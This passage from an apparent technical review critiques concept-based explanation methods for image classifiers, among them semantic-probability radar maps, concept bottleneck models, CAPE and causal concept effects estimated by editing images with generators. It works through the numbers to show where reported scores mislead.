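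AS-XAI gave the partly visible cat scores of 0.09 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog". The difference of 0.02 is below the limit of 0.1, so the result was "not sure". Sun and colleagues note that people might take the animal for a dog, a leopard, a tiger or a plush toy. They don't explain how they combined the scores for separate parts into one number per class.

### Whether the diagrams correct overconfidence

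A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply. If it assigns a probability of 99 per cent to its predictions for 1,000 pictures and only 900 are correct, it is overconfident. If about 990 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of many predictions, so a single photograph can't demonstrate overconfidence, especially when the prediction is correct.

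Three of the four predictions were correct. The developers call the network overconfident because people would find the pictures difficult, but a network can be good at classifying such pictures. The network's 97.7 per cent confidence for the back view was also very close to its 97.5 per cent accuracy on its test pictures.

The classifier was wrong about the blanket, which a person would recognise easily. The softmax function had to divide 100 per cent between cat and dog, although the blanket is neither. S-XAI's low scores are useful here because they show that the picture lacks the expected parts. But S-XAI produced the same sentence for the blanket as for the Ragdoll seen from behind, so a user who relied on the wording would treat a wrong prediction and a correct one alike. The softmax probability was slightly higher for the real cat, but two pictures aren't enough to show that it is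 the better guide.

S-XAI would also give "not sure" for some cats that the network recognises easily, because a semantic probability is a rank among reference pictures. If the three dog scores are 0 for every cat, the sentence is "not sure" whenever all three cat scores are below 0.2. This happens for about 20 per cent of cats if the three cat scores always rise and fall together, and for 0.8 per cent if they are independent. A better network wouldn't change these shares, so they needn't match the network's error rate.

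Both papers present selected cases. Neither paper's main text reports a measure of calibration, a test of whether predictions with low scores are more often wrong, or an experiment with readers. S-XAI's cat and dog collection was large enough for a better test, since it has 12,500 test pictures and an error rate of 2.5 per cent implies about 310 mistakes. Xu and colleagues could have counted the mistakes among the 500 pictures with the smallest differences between cat and dog scores, and among the 500 with the lowest softmax probabilities. If the first group contained more mistakes, S-XAI would add useful information to the classifier's own confidence.

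That comparison would still not show how the displays affect readers. Researchers could ask people whether to accept each prediction, with and without the diagram, and include plenty of wrong predictions. People might accept more mistakes when the generated sentence sounds confident and reject correct answers when it sounds doubtful. Until someone tests this, the claim that these displays correct overconfidence is unsupported.

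### The liger and the tapir

Sun and colleagues also used AS-XAI on animals outside the network's classes. For this test, they trained the network on 50 kinds of animal and gave it a picture of a liger, the offspring of a male lion and a female tiger. The network's top answer was "lion", with a probability of 57.4 per cent. AS-XAI matched parts of the picture with both lions and tigers, which Sun and colleagues present as a discovery of the two parent species.

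The paper doesn't report which class the network ranked second. If most of the remaining 42.6 per cent went to "tiger", the ordinary softmax output would already have shown both parents.

The network's top answer for a tapir was "pig", at only 5.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, although an even split over 50 classes would give 2 per cent. AS-XAI linked the ears to a donkey, the head to a pig, the nose to an elephant, and the eyes and legs to a rhinoceros. These matches scored above 0.6.

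The descriptions are easy to understand, and they may help someone who has never seen a tapir. But a score of 0.6 is weak evidence for a match selected from 50 classes. If a part's scores for just five classes were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest would exceed 0.6 in 92 per cent of cases. With 50 classes, it almost always would. The scores for a real animal aren't random, so the calculation shows only that the threshold is too low to rule out chance matches. Running the same search on a photograph of a chair would be a simple control.

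Neither case supports the claim about overconfidence, because the network's probabilities were already low.

### The shape of a radar map

Readers tend to notice the size and shape of a radar map's polygon before they look at the separate axes. For six axes, its area is

area = ½ sin 60° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁)

where r₁ to r₆ are the scores in the order of the axes. Each score is multiplied by its neighbours, so the same six numbers can produce different areas:

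| Scores | Cat axes side by side | Cat and dog axes alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on each cat axis, 0.1 on each dog axis | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 on all six axes | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The clear cat has the larger polygon in one axis order, but in the other its polygon is only about a third the size of the ambiguous picture's. Feldman (2012), in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objects to filled radar charts because moving the measures to different axes can reverse a ranking. *Off the radar here are some alternatives*, an article in *Significance*, adds that people who see the same radar chart repeatedly come to treat its shape as a unique and accurate profile of the data.

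The order of the axes has a modest effect on how people group such shapes. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 15 students to sort small radar-like figures with eight axes into groups. The median quality of the grouping, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 when neighbouring axes showed similar measures and 0.69 when they showed dissimilar ones, which makes the figures spikier. Irrelevant axes did much more harm, lowering quality from 0.85 when every axis helped to distinguish the groups to 0.55 when two of the eight didn't. This suggests that leaving uninformative concepts out of a semantic probability diagram may matter more than finding the best order.

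Circular charts are also harder to read in general. In *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022), accuracy was 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points lower for circular charts than for charts with straight axes, depending on the subject matter.

Bubbles are also hard to read because people may judge them by width or by area. If the score sets the radius, a bubble for 0.5 has only a quarter of the area of a bubble for 1. In *Rose Charts*, Kiesel, Riehmann and Froehlich (2025) found a similar effect with circle sectors filled outwards from the centre. On average, their 100 participants read a sector filled to 50 per cent of its radius as about 35 per cent. Below about 65 per cent, people seemed to judge mainly by area, and above it increasingly by length. Errors also grew when the chart's diameter shrank from 27 to 13.5 millimetres. The size of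 the error might differ for whole bubbles, but the recommendation to use bar charts where possible applies equally to six or eight concept scores.

### Scores with different reference pictures

A bar chart would solve the problems caused by the radar map's shape, but not the problems with its numbers. The cat axes rank a picture among photographs of cats, and the dog axes presumably rank it among photographs of dogs, so equal distances from the centre aren't equally strong evidence for "cat" and "dog".

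Suppose 60 per cent of the cat photographs and 20 per cent of the dog photographs cut off the legs. If pictures without legs rank lowest, legs typical of those visible in each collection score 0.8 on the cat axis and 0.6 on the dog axis. The 0.2 gap comes entirely from how people photograph their pets, but it is enough to change S-XAI's wording from "confusing" to "perhaps".

In AS-XAI, a part can also count as "vivid" because of its rank weight rather than its semantic probability. A more informative display would show the two values separately and put a few reference photographs beside each axis to show what high and low scores look like.

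### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with longer explanations. They recruited 125 people online and gave some of them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they saw. The program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four possible classes, and the class with the highest total was the predicted network answer. The others saw ten example images for each class instead.

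| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would have given the network's answer, so the failures came from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Even with eight concepts, the advantage over example images was under five percentage points, and results within each group varied by more than 20 points. When asked about the trade-off between simplicity and correctness, 82 per cent of those asked preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64.

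By this standard, six axes or eight bubbles are manageable. The method also supplies the scores, so readers don't have to tick anything. But this makes mistakes in the scores harder to notice. A reader who sees a high value for "cat's legs" can check whether the photograph shows legs, but not whether the five units that produce the score respond to legs, fur or the edge of a carpet.

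## Other ways to attach probabilities to concepts

Despite its name, a semantic probability is a rank among reference pictures. Other methods also attach numbers to concepts or to parts of an image, and some of these numbers are closer to real probabilities. The methods estimate different things, and an analyst could check only some of the estimates against a known answer.

### Attributes for each filter

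Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, generate sentences that name a bird's species and list reasons, such as a black crown, a long neck and a red eye. They used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with five captions per photograph. From the captions they extracted 9,649 phrases such as "orange beak", which they call attributes. They then explained a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the species:

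1. For each filter in the last convolutional layer and each attribute, they add up the filter's rescaled activations over all photographs whose captions mention the attribute.
2. They multiply this sum by a weight that is higher for phrases found in fewer photographs' captions. This gives each filter a distribution over attributes, p(t | f).
3. For a new photograph x, they multiply each filter's activation by its weight for the predicted class c, and rescale the products to get the filter's importance, p(f | x, c).
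4. They combine the two: p(t | x, c) = Σₖ p(t | fₖ) p(fₖ | x, c).
5. They put the five highest-scoring attributes into a fixed sentence.

Guo and colleagues define the result as the probability that attribute t is the reason for the prediction. The first two steps have the form of Bayes' rule, a likelihood times a prior, but this prior is higher for rare attributes, whereas a real prior would be higher for common ones. Suppose a filter's activations for three photographs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the first caption mentions a red crown, and all three mention a short beak. Adding the activations of the photographs whose captions mention each phrase gives 0.6 for "red crown" and 1.0 for "short beak". If the weight is the logarithm of the number of photographs divided by the number whose captions mention the phrase, it is 1.10 for "red crown" and 0 for "short beak", and multiplying by these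 weights reverses the order. This is a sensible way to find distinctive attributes, but the results are better read as importance weights than as probabilities.

The formula also doesn't always give the result they want in their own example, where one filter responds to both blue and black heads and another responds only to blue ones. If only the first is active, they say, "black head" is the more probable explanation. That would be correct Bayesian reasoning, because the second filter's inactivity is evidence against blue. However, step 4 only averages the filters' distributions, so if the first filter's distribution is half blue and half black, the result is a tie.

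One test used the distributions to locate attributes in photographs. In 38.7 per cent of cases, the predicted position was within a fifth of the bird's size from the correct body part. Random positions achieved 12.6 per cent, and a version with the same filter weights for every attribute achieved 28.1 per cent. Much of the success therefore came from finding the bird rather than the specific body part. In a search for photographs by attribute, the method found 30.9 per cent of those whose captions mentioned the attribute. The sentences resembled human captions slightly more when the classifier was right (a BLEU text similarity score of 0.415) than when it was wrong (0.381).

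These tests check whether the bird has the attribute, not whether the attribute led to the prediction. When the network misclassified a Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow, the sentence included "long tail", and Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had wrongly used tail length to distinguish the species. But step 1 credits a filter's activation to every attribute in the caption, so a filter that responds to something else about long-tailed birds could produce the same sentence.

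### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), one part of the network scores concepts such as "curved beak", and another predicts the class from those scores alone. In the original design, people label the concepts in the training data, and each score estimates the probability that the label is "present". Of the numbers compared here, this is the easiest to check, because it only requires labelled photographs that the model hasn't seen.

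Labels are expensive, so many later models use the image-text model CLIP instead. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) introduced SALF-CBM, a version that also records where each concept occurs. They take a list of concepts written by GPT-3 and draw a red circle at each of 49 positions in a training image, one at a time. CLIP's representation of the image tends to reflect what is inside the circle, so the similarity between the marked image and a phrase such as "a flashing light" gives a score for that concept at that position. They then train a layer to reproduce the pattern of these scores from an existing network's activations. Finally, they average the layer's output for each concept over the positions and train another layer to predict the class from these averages.

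The scores are similarities, not probabilities. The training objective doesn't depend on the average or scale of each concept's scores, so a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. Each concept's contribution to a class is still exact, because it is the concept's score times a weight.

| Final layer | Model | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero weights | Original network | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
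| | Earlier CLIP-based CBM | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| | SALF-CBM | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Unrestricted | Original network | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| | SALF-CBM | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

Benou and Riklin Raviv conclude that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy, but their results may have a less encouraging explanation. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that if the concept layer and the final layer are both weighted sums, together they are equivalent to one weighted sum of the original activations. In their experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, linear bottlenecks stayed above 85 per cent accuracy even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. With a nonlinear step in the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

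SALF-CBM is linear in the same way. For ImageNet, it computes 4,741 concepts from only 2,048 channels, so the bottleneck is wider than its input and the model's accuracy is almost no evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Better evidence comes from a study in which 25 people judged whether the highest-scoring images for a concept matched its name. SALF-CBM's concepts did better than automatically labelled units of the original network. SALF-CBM also outlined objects more accurately than several saliency methods, but that test used class names as the concepts, so the result is weak evidence for a concept like "a flashing light".

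### Correct concept scores from the wrong evidence

Concept scores are hard to check even with human labels, because CBMs for CUB usually learn from labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, even those that hide the labelled part. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A standard CBM agreed with the species-level labels 94.8 per cent of the time, so it almost certainly inferred some attributes from the species.

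They also trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs and got at most 37.5 per cent of species right, compared with 72.6 per cent for the CBM. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict limit, but the large gap suggests that the CBM's scores carry a lot of information besides the named attributes.

When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept's score to a small patch of the bird image and trained on species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The model was often using the head to predict the colour of the body. Training on annotations of individual images changed these figures to 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts.

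Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, address this by also training on outlines of the relevant parts. Their model, EA-CBM, had the best concept scores and locations of 13 bottleneck models on all six datasets with marked regions. Removing the objectives that used the outlines lowered its location score by 35 to 81 percentage points, while its class and concept predictions stayed about as accurate. This is good evidence that a concept score can be right for the wrong reason. (The location score is also lenient, since a 90 × 90 pixel window around the peak only has to touch the correct region.)

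### Dividing the class probability among regions

*CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) splits the class probability among regions of the image. The class maps of Zhou and colleagues already divide the logit this way, but the softmax function doesn't preserve the division. Suppose an image has two regions, with scores of (4, 0) and (0, 0) for two classes. Averaging the scores and then applying softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Applying softmax in each region and then averaging gives 0.74.

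CAPE avoids the problem by replacing the output layer. It applies softmax twice, once over the classes within each region and once over the regions, and multiplies the results:

P(r, s, k) = [exp(Mₖ(r, s) + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ(r, s) + bⱼ)] × [exp(m(r, s)) / (sum of exp(m) over all regions)]

Here Mₖ(r, s) + bₖ is the score for class k at position (r, s), and m(r, s) is the average of these scores over all classes. Regions with a higher average get more weight. In the example, with no constants, m is 2 in the first region and 0 in the second, so the regions get weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Within them, the first class has probabilities of 0.982 and 0.5. The regions therefore contribute 0.865 and 0.060 to the first class's probability, which is exactly their sum, 0.925.

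Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Siberian husky, which CAPE gave a probability of 12.8 per cent for "husky" and 10.9 per cent for "malamute". Subtracting one map from the other shows where the gap of 1.9 percentage points comes from. The five regions that most favour "husky" add 5.9 points and the five that most favour "malamute" subtract 4.8, which leaves 1.1 points, or 58 per cent of the gap. The ten strongest regions on each side account for 1.6 points and the fifteen strongest for 1.8. The small gap is therefore the difference between much larger contributions on each side, and one region alone favours "husky" by 2.3 points. An ordinary saliency map for each breed would have highlighted similar areas without showing this.

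The regions have no names, so a person still has to identify what they contain. For photographs of white blood cells, Chowdhury and colleagues used a second network to outline the nucleus and the cytoplasm, then added up the shares of probability for each part. In one version of the classifier, trained to detect a form of leukaemia, regions outside the cell accounted for 55.5 per cent of the total probability and the nucleus for 18.3 per cent. The area outside the cell is the largest, but a doctor would still want to know what the classifier was using there.

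These shares explain only the new output layer. On ImageNet, CAPE fitted to an existing ResNet-50 was 74.4 per cent accurate, compared with 76.1 per cent for the ordinary classifier, and the two gave the same answer for only 88 per cent of images. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the ordinary classifier. The regions' shares add up correctly to CAPE's total probability, but that total is much too low. A version trained from the start was right 74.6 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was 6.8 per cent.

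### Plotting the output against a concept

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, compare two probabilities for each picture. They copy the part of the network after a chosen layer and retrain the copy to detect a concept. They then run a set of unlabelled pictures through both versions and plot the probability of the class against the probability of the concept. Empty corners of the plot indicate how the two are related:

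- If no picture has a high class probability and a low concept probability, the concept appears necessary for the class.
- If none has a high concept probability and a low class probability, it appears sufficient.
- If none has high values for both, the concept and the class appear incompatible.
- If none has low values for both, at least one of them appears always to be present.

They turn each pattern into a score from 0 to 1. For "necessary", they count a picture as a counterexample at threshold t if its class probability is above t and its concept probability is below 1 − t. They compute an F1 score, which combines two measures of how rare counterexamples are, and average it over all thresholds. If the two probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 0.5.

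In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, each captioned with the correct word. The caption "dog" had a necessity score of 0.98 for the class "dog", while a network trained with random captions showed no clear relationship. When they tested the first network on a mix of matching and mismatched captions, the caption "cat" had an incompatibility score of 0.96 with "dog", even though a directional derivative like TCAV's was positive for every picture, which implied the opposite.

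The 0.5 baseline fails when concepts and classes aren't equally common. Suppose 90 per cent of pictures contain a concept, 10 per cent belong to a class, the two are independent, and both classifiers are always certain. The concept then scores 0.9 as "necessary", because few pictures belong to the class and lack the concept. In a network with hundreds of classes, common things like trees and people will tend to score well for this reason.

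The plots also can't show as much as the title suggests. For the earlier two-unit network, which encodes stripes but uses only the mane, a plot of ordinary zebra and horse photographs would make stripes look necessary for "zebra". The mismatched captions avoided this problem because they separated the word from the animal. But Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili recommend pictures like those the network will normally receive, which usually preserve the correlations that make the plots misleading.

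### The numbers side by side

| Method | What the number estimates | Labels needed | Can it be checked against truth? | Does it refer to the classifier's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic probability | A picture's rank for a concept among reference pictures | Hand-painted pairs in S-XAI; class labels and names for the parts in AS-XAI | No, because the rank depends on the chosen references | No |
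| Attribute distributions (Guo and colleagues) | How far an attribute accounts for the predicted class | Captions or attribute labels | Only whether the attribute is present | Yes, through the class weights |
| CBM with concept labels | The probability that a concept is labelled "present" | Concept and class labels | Yes, though not whether it comes from the right evidence | Yes, the class is computed from it |
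| SALF-CBM | Similarity between part of an image and a phrase | Class labels | Partly, by comparing its ranking of images with human labels | Yes, for the new classifier |
| CAPE | A region's share of the class probability | Class labels, or an already trained classifier | Only the total, against class labels | Yes, for the new output layer |
| Concept-strength plot | How the class and concept probabilities vary together | Example pictures of the concept | The concept probability can, but not the causal reading | Yes, but only as a correlation |

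## Measuring the causal effect of a concept by changing the image

If two concepts nearly always appear together, ordinary photographs can't reveal which one a classifier uses. We can find out by changing one concept in a picture and leaving the other alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) based a measure on this idea in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*.

Their opening example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. In its training photographs, the presence of a car has a correlation of 0.8 with that of a bicycle, but the classifier has learned not to rely on cars, so editing them out would hardly change its output for "bicycle". Many explanation methods would still give "car" as a reason for that output. This is confounding, as with the zebras' stripes and manes. The concept and the class occur together in the data, so the concept seems to matter even where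 the classifier doesn't use it.

Suppose half the photographs show a bicycle, and cars appear in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The correlation between bicycles and cars is then 0.8. A classifier that is always right gives an average bicycle probability of 0.9 for photographs with cars and 0.1 for photographs without them. This difference comes entirely from how often bicycles and cars appear together in the collection.

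### The do-operator and CaCE

The do-operator is a notation for interventions. The expression do(C = 1) means making concept C present in every picture, whatever else the picture contains, and do(C = 0) means making it absent. The causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where f is the classifier's output for a class and E is the average over pictures. The plain conditional difference leaves out the intervention:

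E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0]

The conditional difference compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. For the bicycle classifier, CaCE is about 0 and the conditional difference is 0.8.

The conditional difference equals the causal effect if the concept occurs independently of everything else that affects the output. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) relies on this when it computes an "interventional effect" as a conditional difference on a balanced test set. This requires no image editing, but an analyst can only balance labelled features.

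CaCE assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues point out that this fails for concepts that exclude each other, since a bar can't become red and stay green. It is also unclear what to hold fixed when one concept causes another. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) assume that makeup affects whether a face appears to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. They studied young women without makeup whom a classifier had labelled unattractive. Adding makeup alone changed the label with a probability of 0.353, which rose to 0.410 when the nose and eyebrows could change too. Both figures are valid, but only the second includes the effect makeup has through the nose and eyebrows.

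Changing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a bench detector that gives a high score if a bench is wooden or stands on a beach. For a wooden bench on a beach, the score stays high if only the material or only the setting changes, and drops when both change.

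### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single red or green bar and trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Because they controlled the drawing process, they could redraw any bar in the other colour without moving or resizing it. The average change this caused in the network's output was therefore the true effect of colour.

When 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.00, but the conditional difference was 0.21 and the TCAV score was 0.76. The network still ignored colour when the proportions were 90 and 10 per cent. At 99 and 1 per cent, the true effect was 0.58, while the other two measures were both 1.00. The network also used colour when 99 per cent of the horizontal bars and half the vertical ones were red, with a true effect of 0.39, perhaps because a green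 bar was then almost certain to be vertical.

The conditional differences are close to what the data alone would produce. With classes of equal size, a perfect classifier that ignores colour has a conditional difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 in the first case and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the second. A classifier that uses only colour has a conditional difference of 1, so the measure barely distinguishes the two classifiers in the second case.

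TCAV and CaCE measure different things, so Goyal and colleagues should have been more careful in describing TCAV as overestimating the concept's importance. TCAV counts only how often the logit would rise, and its neutral score is 0.5. CaCE is the average change in probability, which runs from −1 to 1 and is neutral at 0. Red could raise the logit for every picture and change the probability by 0.58 on average, in which case a TCAV score of 1.00 and a CaCE of 0.58 would both be correct.

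Even a TCAV score of 0.76 and a measured effect of 0.00 don't necessarily conflict. Suppose the logit for "horizontal" exceeds the other class's logit by 10, and making the bar red widens the gap by 0.5. The probability rises from 0.99995 to 0.99997, a change that rounds to 0.00, but TCAV counts the picture as positive. To test TCAV's accuracy, the researchers would have to measure the same quantity, such as the direction of the change in the logit, with both methods.

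### Generating the second picture

Nobody can redraw a photograph as easily as a bar. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. Theirs also received labels for the class and the concept. They used it in two ways:

- **Decoder only:** They drew a random code, decoded it once with the concept and once without, and compared the classifier's outputs for the two generated pictures.
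- **Encoder and decoder:** They encoded a real picture, reversed its concept label, decoded the result and compared it with the original. This also works for a chosen set of pictures, such as the classifier's mistakes.

In a test with real scenes, they pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position. They chose these two classes because the network often confused them. With classes easier to tell apart, the object did not affect the classifiers' output. They also trained classifiers to label faces as female or male and measured the effect of blonde hair. The true effect was unknown, so they used edits by StarGAN, a network that changes attributes of faces, as the reference.

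| Concept | Share in the two classes | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Object in bathroom or shower | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
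| Blonde hair, women and men | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The decoder-only estimates were within about 0.06 of the true effect in all eight settings with bars or pasted objects. The encoder-and-decoder estimates were often only half the true effect, and one was 0.04 instead of 0.39. This is probably because the encoder stores the colour in the code, so the decoder's output can depend less on the reversed label.

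For blonde hair, the encoder-and-decoder estimates almost matched the StarGAN ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods compare a real photograph with an edited version, and the two generators could make the same mistakes.

Goyal and colleagues also propose two diagnostic tests, which they ran on pictures of coloured digits. In the first, the class itself is the concept, so changing it should have a large effect. The average effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The maximum is 0.2 because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten class probabilities by 1. In the second test, they assigned a meaningless label to half the pictures at random. The label's effect should be zero, and they measured 0.003.

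They warn that passing these tests doesn't prove an estimate correct, although failing them suggests it is badly wrong. The random label is also too easy a control for confounding because it is independent of everything in the picture, so the test can't detect a generator that mixes up correlated concepts. A harder test would use a concept that is correlated with the class but known to have no effect, such as colour in the bars with a 60/40 split.

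### When an edit changes more than the concept

A generator can learn from its training pictures the same correlations that CaCE is supposed to remove. If bicycles usually appear with cars, a generator asked to add a bicycle may add a car too. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier editing method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older, because age and beards were correlated among the men in the data.

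Such side effects can make a concept appear to have a causal effect when it has none. Suppose a classifier of men and women ignores age, but a dark chin lowers its probability for "woman" by 0.5. If editing the age of faces also darkens the chin in one face out of ten, the estimated effect of age is −0.05.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, look for the smallest realistic change that reverses a prediction while preserving correlations between features. That helps a user who wants a believable picture of a different outcome, but CaCE requires pictures that break those correlations. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) tries to correct for such correlations. Its training set of about 20,000 faces had a strong association between sex and hair colour, and the aim was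 to generate faces of one sex with the hair colours of the whole population. The correction reduced the measured distance from the desired set of pictures by roughly 40 to 50 per cent, so a considerable mismatch remained.

The editing procedure can cause spillover by itself. Many current editors are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise both with and without a description of the desired picture, and a common technique called guidance exaggerates the difference:

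guided estimate = estimate without description + ω × (estimate with description − estimate without description)

A larger ω strengthens the requested change, but it also strengthens attributes in the description that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that requesting a smile could make a person look older and add glasses. In mammograms, changing breast density increased the number of visible circular skin markers.

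Their remedy is to use one ω for the attributes that should change and another for the rest. They measured spillover by how much better a separate classifier recognised attributes that weren't supposed to change. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the classifier's AUC on those attributes rose by 10.7 percentage points with ordinary guidance and 0.6 with separate weights. The method only works if somebody has listed the attributes and decided which ones the change should affect.

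*PRISM* (2025), a text-guided editor for medical images, reports edits in which only the targeted attribute crossed a classifier's decision threshold. This is encouraging, but another attribute's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing its label, and a shift like that could distort an estimate of CaCE.

An edited picture may also look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that fixed edit steps of size 1 or less barely changed a picture, while steps of 5 or more made it unrealistic. Its method instead adjusts the step size for each picture. The paper also found that using a single edit direction for all pictures could change hair colour, gender and makeup together.

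Controls can show whether a classifier is reacting to the concept or to the editing. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) studied six detectors that flag unusual events in video. It used a diffusion model to regenerate the detectors' numerical input features, guided by a graph of people or objects, their actions and the outcomes. It then compared the detectors' scores for features regenerated from the full graph and from a graph with some items removed, so any artefact of regeneration should affect both versions.

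As a second control, they removed the same number of items at random. Removing the chains that led to an outcome changed all six detectors' scores far more than random removal did, although both moved the features about equally far. This difference disappeared without a training objective that pushed apart the encodings of graphs with and without those chains. When they gave the generator a similar objective, the scores depended on how far the features had moved, not on what had been removed. A generator that learns to exaggerate a contrast can therefore produce the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure.

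Both controls would be useful for image classifiers. An analyst could compare an edited photograph with a copy that was regenerated but otherwise unchanged. Instead of random removal, the analyst could edit an irrelevant area of the same size. S-XAI's painted patches also need this second control.

### Recent tests with image editors

Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN to explain networks that classify celebrity faces. They report the share of pictures for which an edit changes the predicted label, rather than an average change in probability. Giving people grey hair changed the label from "young" to "old" for 58.0 per cent of the men and 18.1 per cent of the women. Adding glasses did so for only 0.2 per cent of people. The researchers acknowledge that the poorer quality of the grey-haired pictures may have contributed to the result.

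For the attractiveness classifier, adding arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 3.4 per cent of young women, while the TCAV score was 0.995. Correlated concepts may have inflated the TCAV score, as Bjøru and colleagues suggest, but a small rise in every logit would also produce both numbers. The results for removing arched eyebrows are harder to reconcile. Removal changed the label to "attractive" for 21.4 per cent of young men, yet the TCAV score for removal among men was 0.011, which implies that removal should almost never push the classifier towards "attractive". Neither method is clearly right here, because the researchers checked only by eye that StarGAN changed nothing but the eyebrows.

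Human checking is more demanding. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a text-guided diffusion editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. Five people judged each pair of original and edited images, and only 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from another passed. A second group of five judged that the editor had changed sex correctly in 96.5 per cent of the passing pairs from the first collection and 98.6 per cent from the second.

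Among the pairs that passed, an ordinary classifier of blond hair changed its answer for 10.3 per cent, and a classifier of smiles for 18.1 per cent. Makeup could explain some of these changes, because the editor tended to remove it from women and the judges were told to tolerate this. The figures also don't give the direction of the changes, so the average effect could be close to zero if half went each way.

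Jung and colleagues then trained the hair classifier to give the same answer for both versions of a face. This reduced the causal effect of sex, measured as the share of answers that changed between versions, to 2.5 per cent. But the conditional difference on ordinary photographs grew. Among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between the sexes in the rate of a given answer rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to traits correlated with sex that the edit does not change, such as hair length.

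Software can do some of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. A program outlined the target object and accepted an edit if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30 per cent outside it did. A second attempt fixed about 20 per cent of the failed edits, and the researchers discarded the rest. The background limit seems loose, since an edit to a bird could change a quarter of the surrounding scene and still pass.

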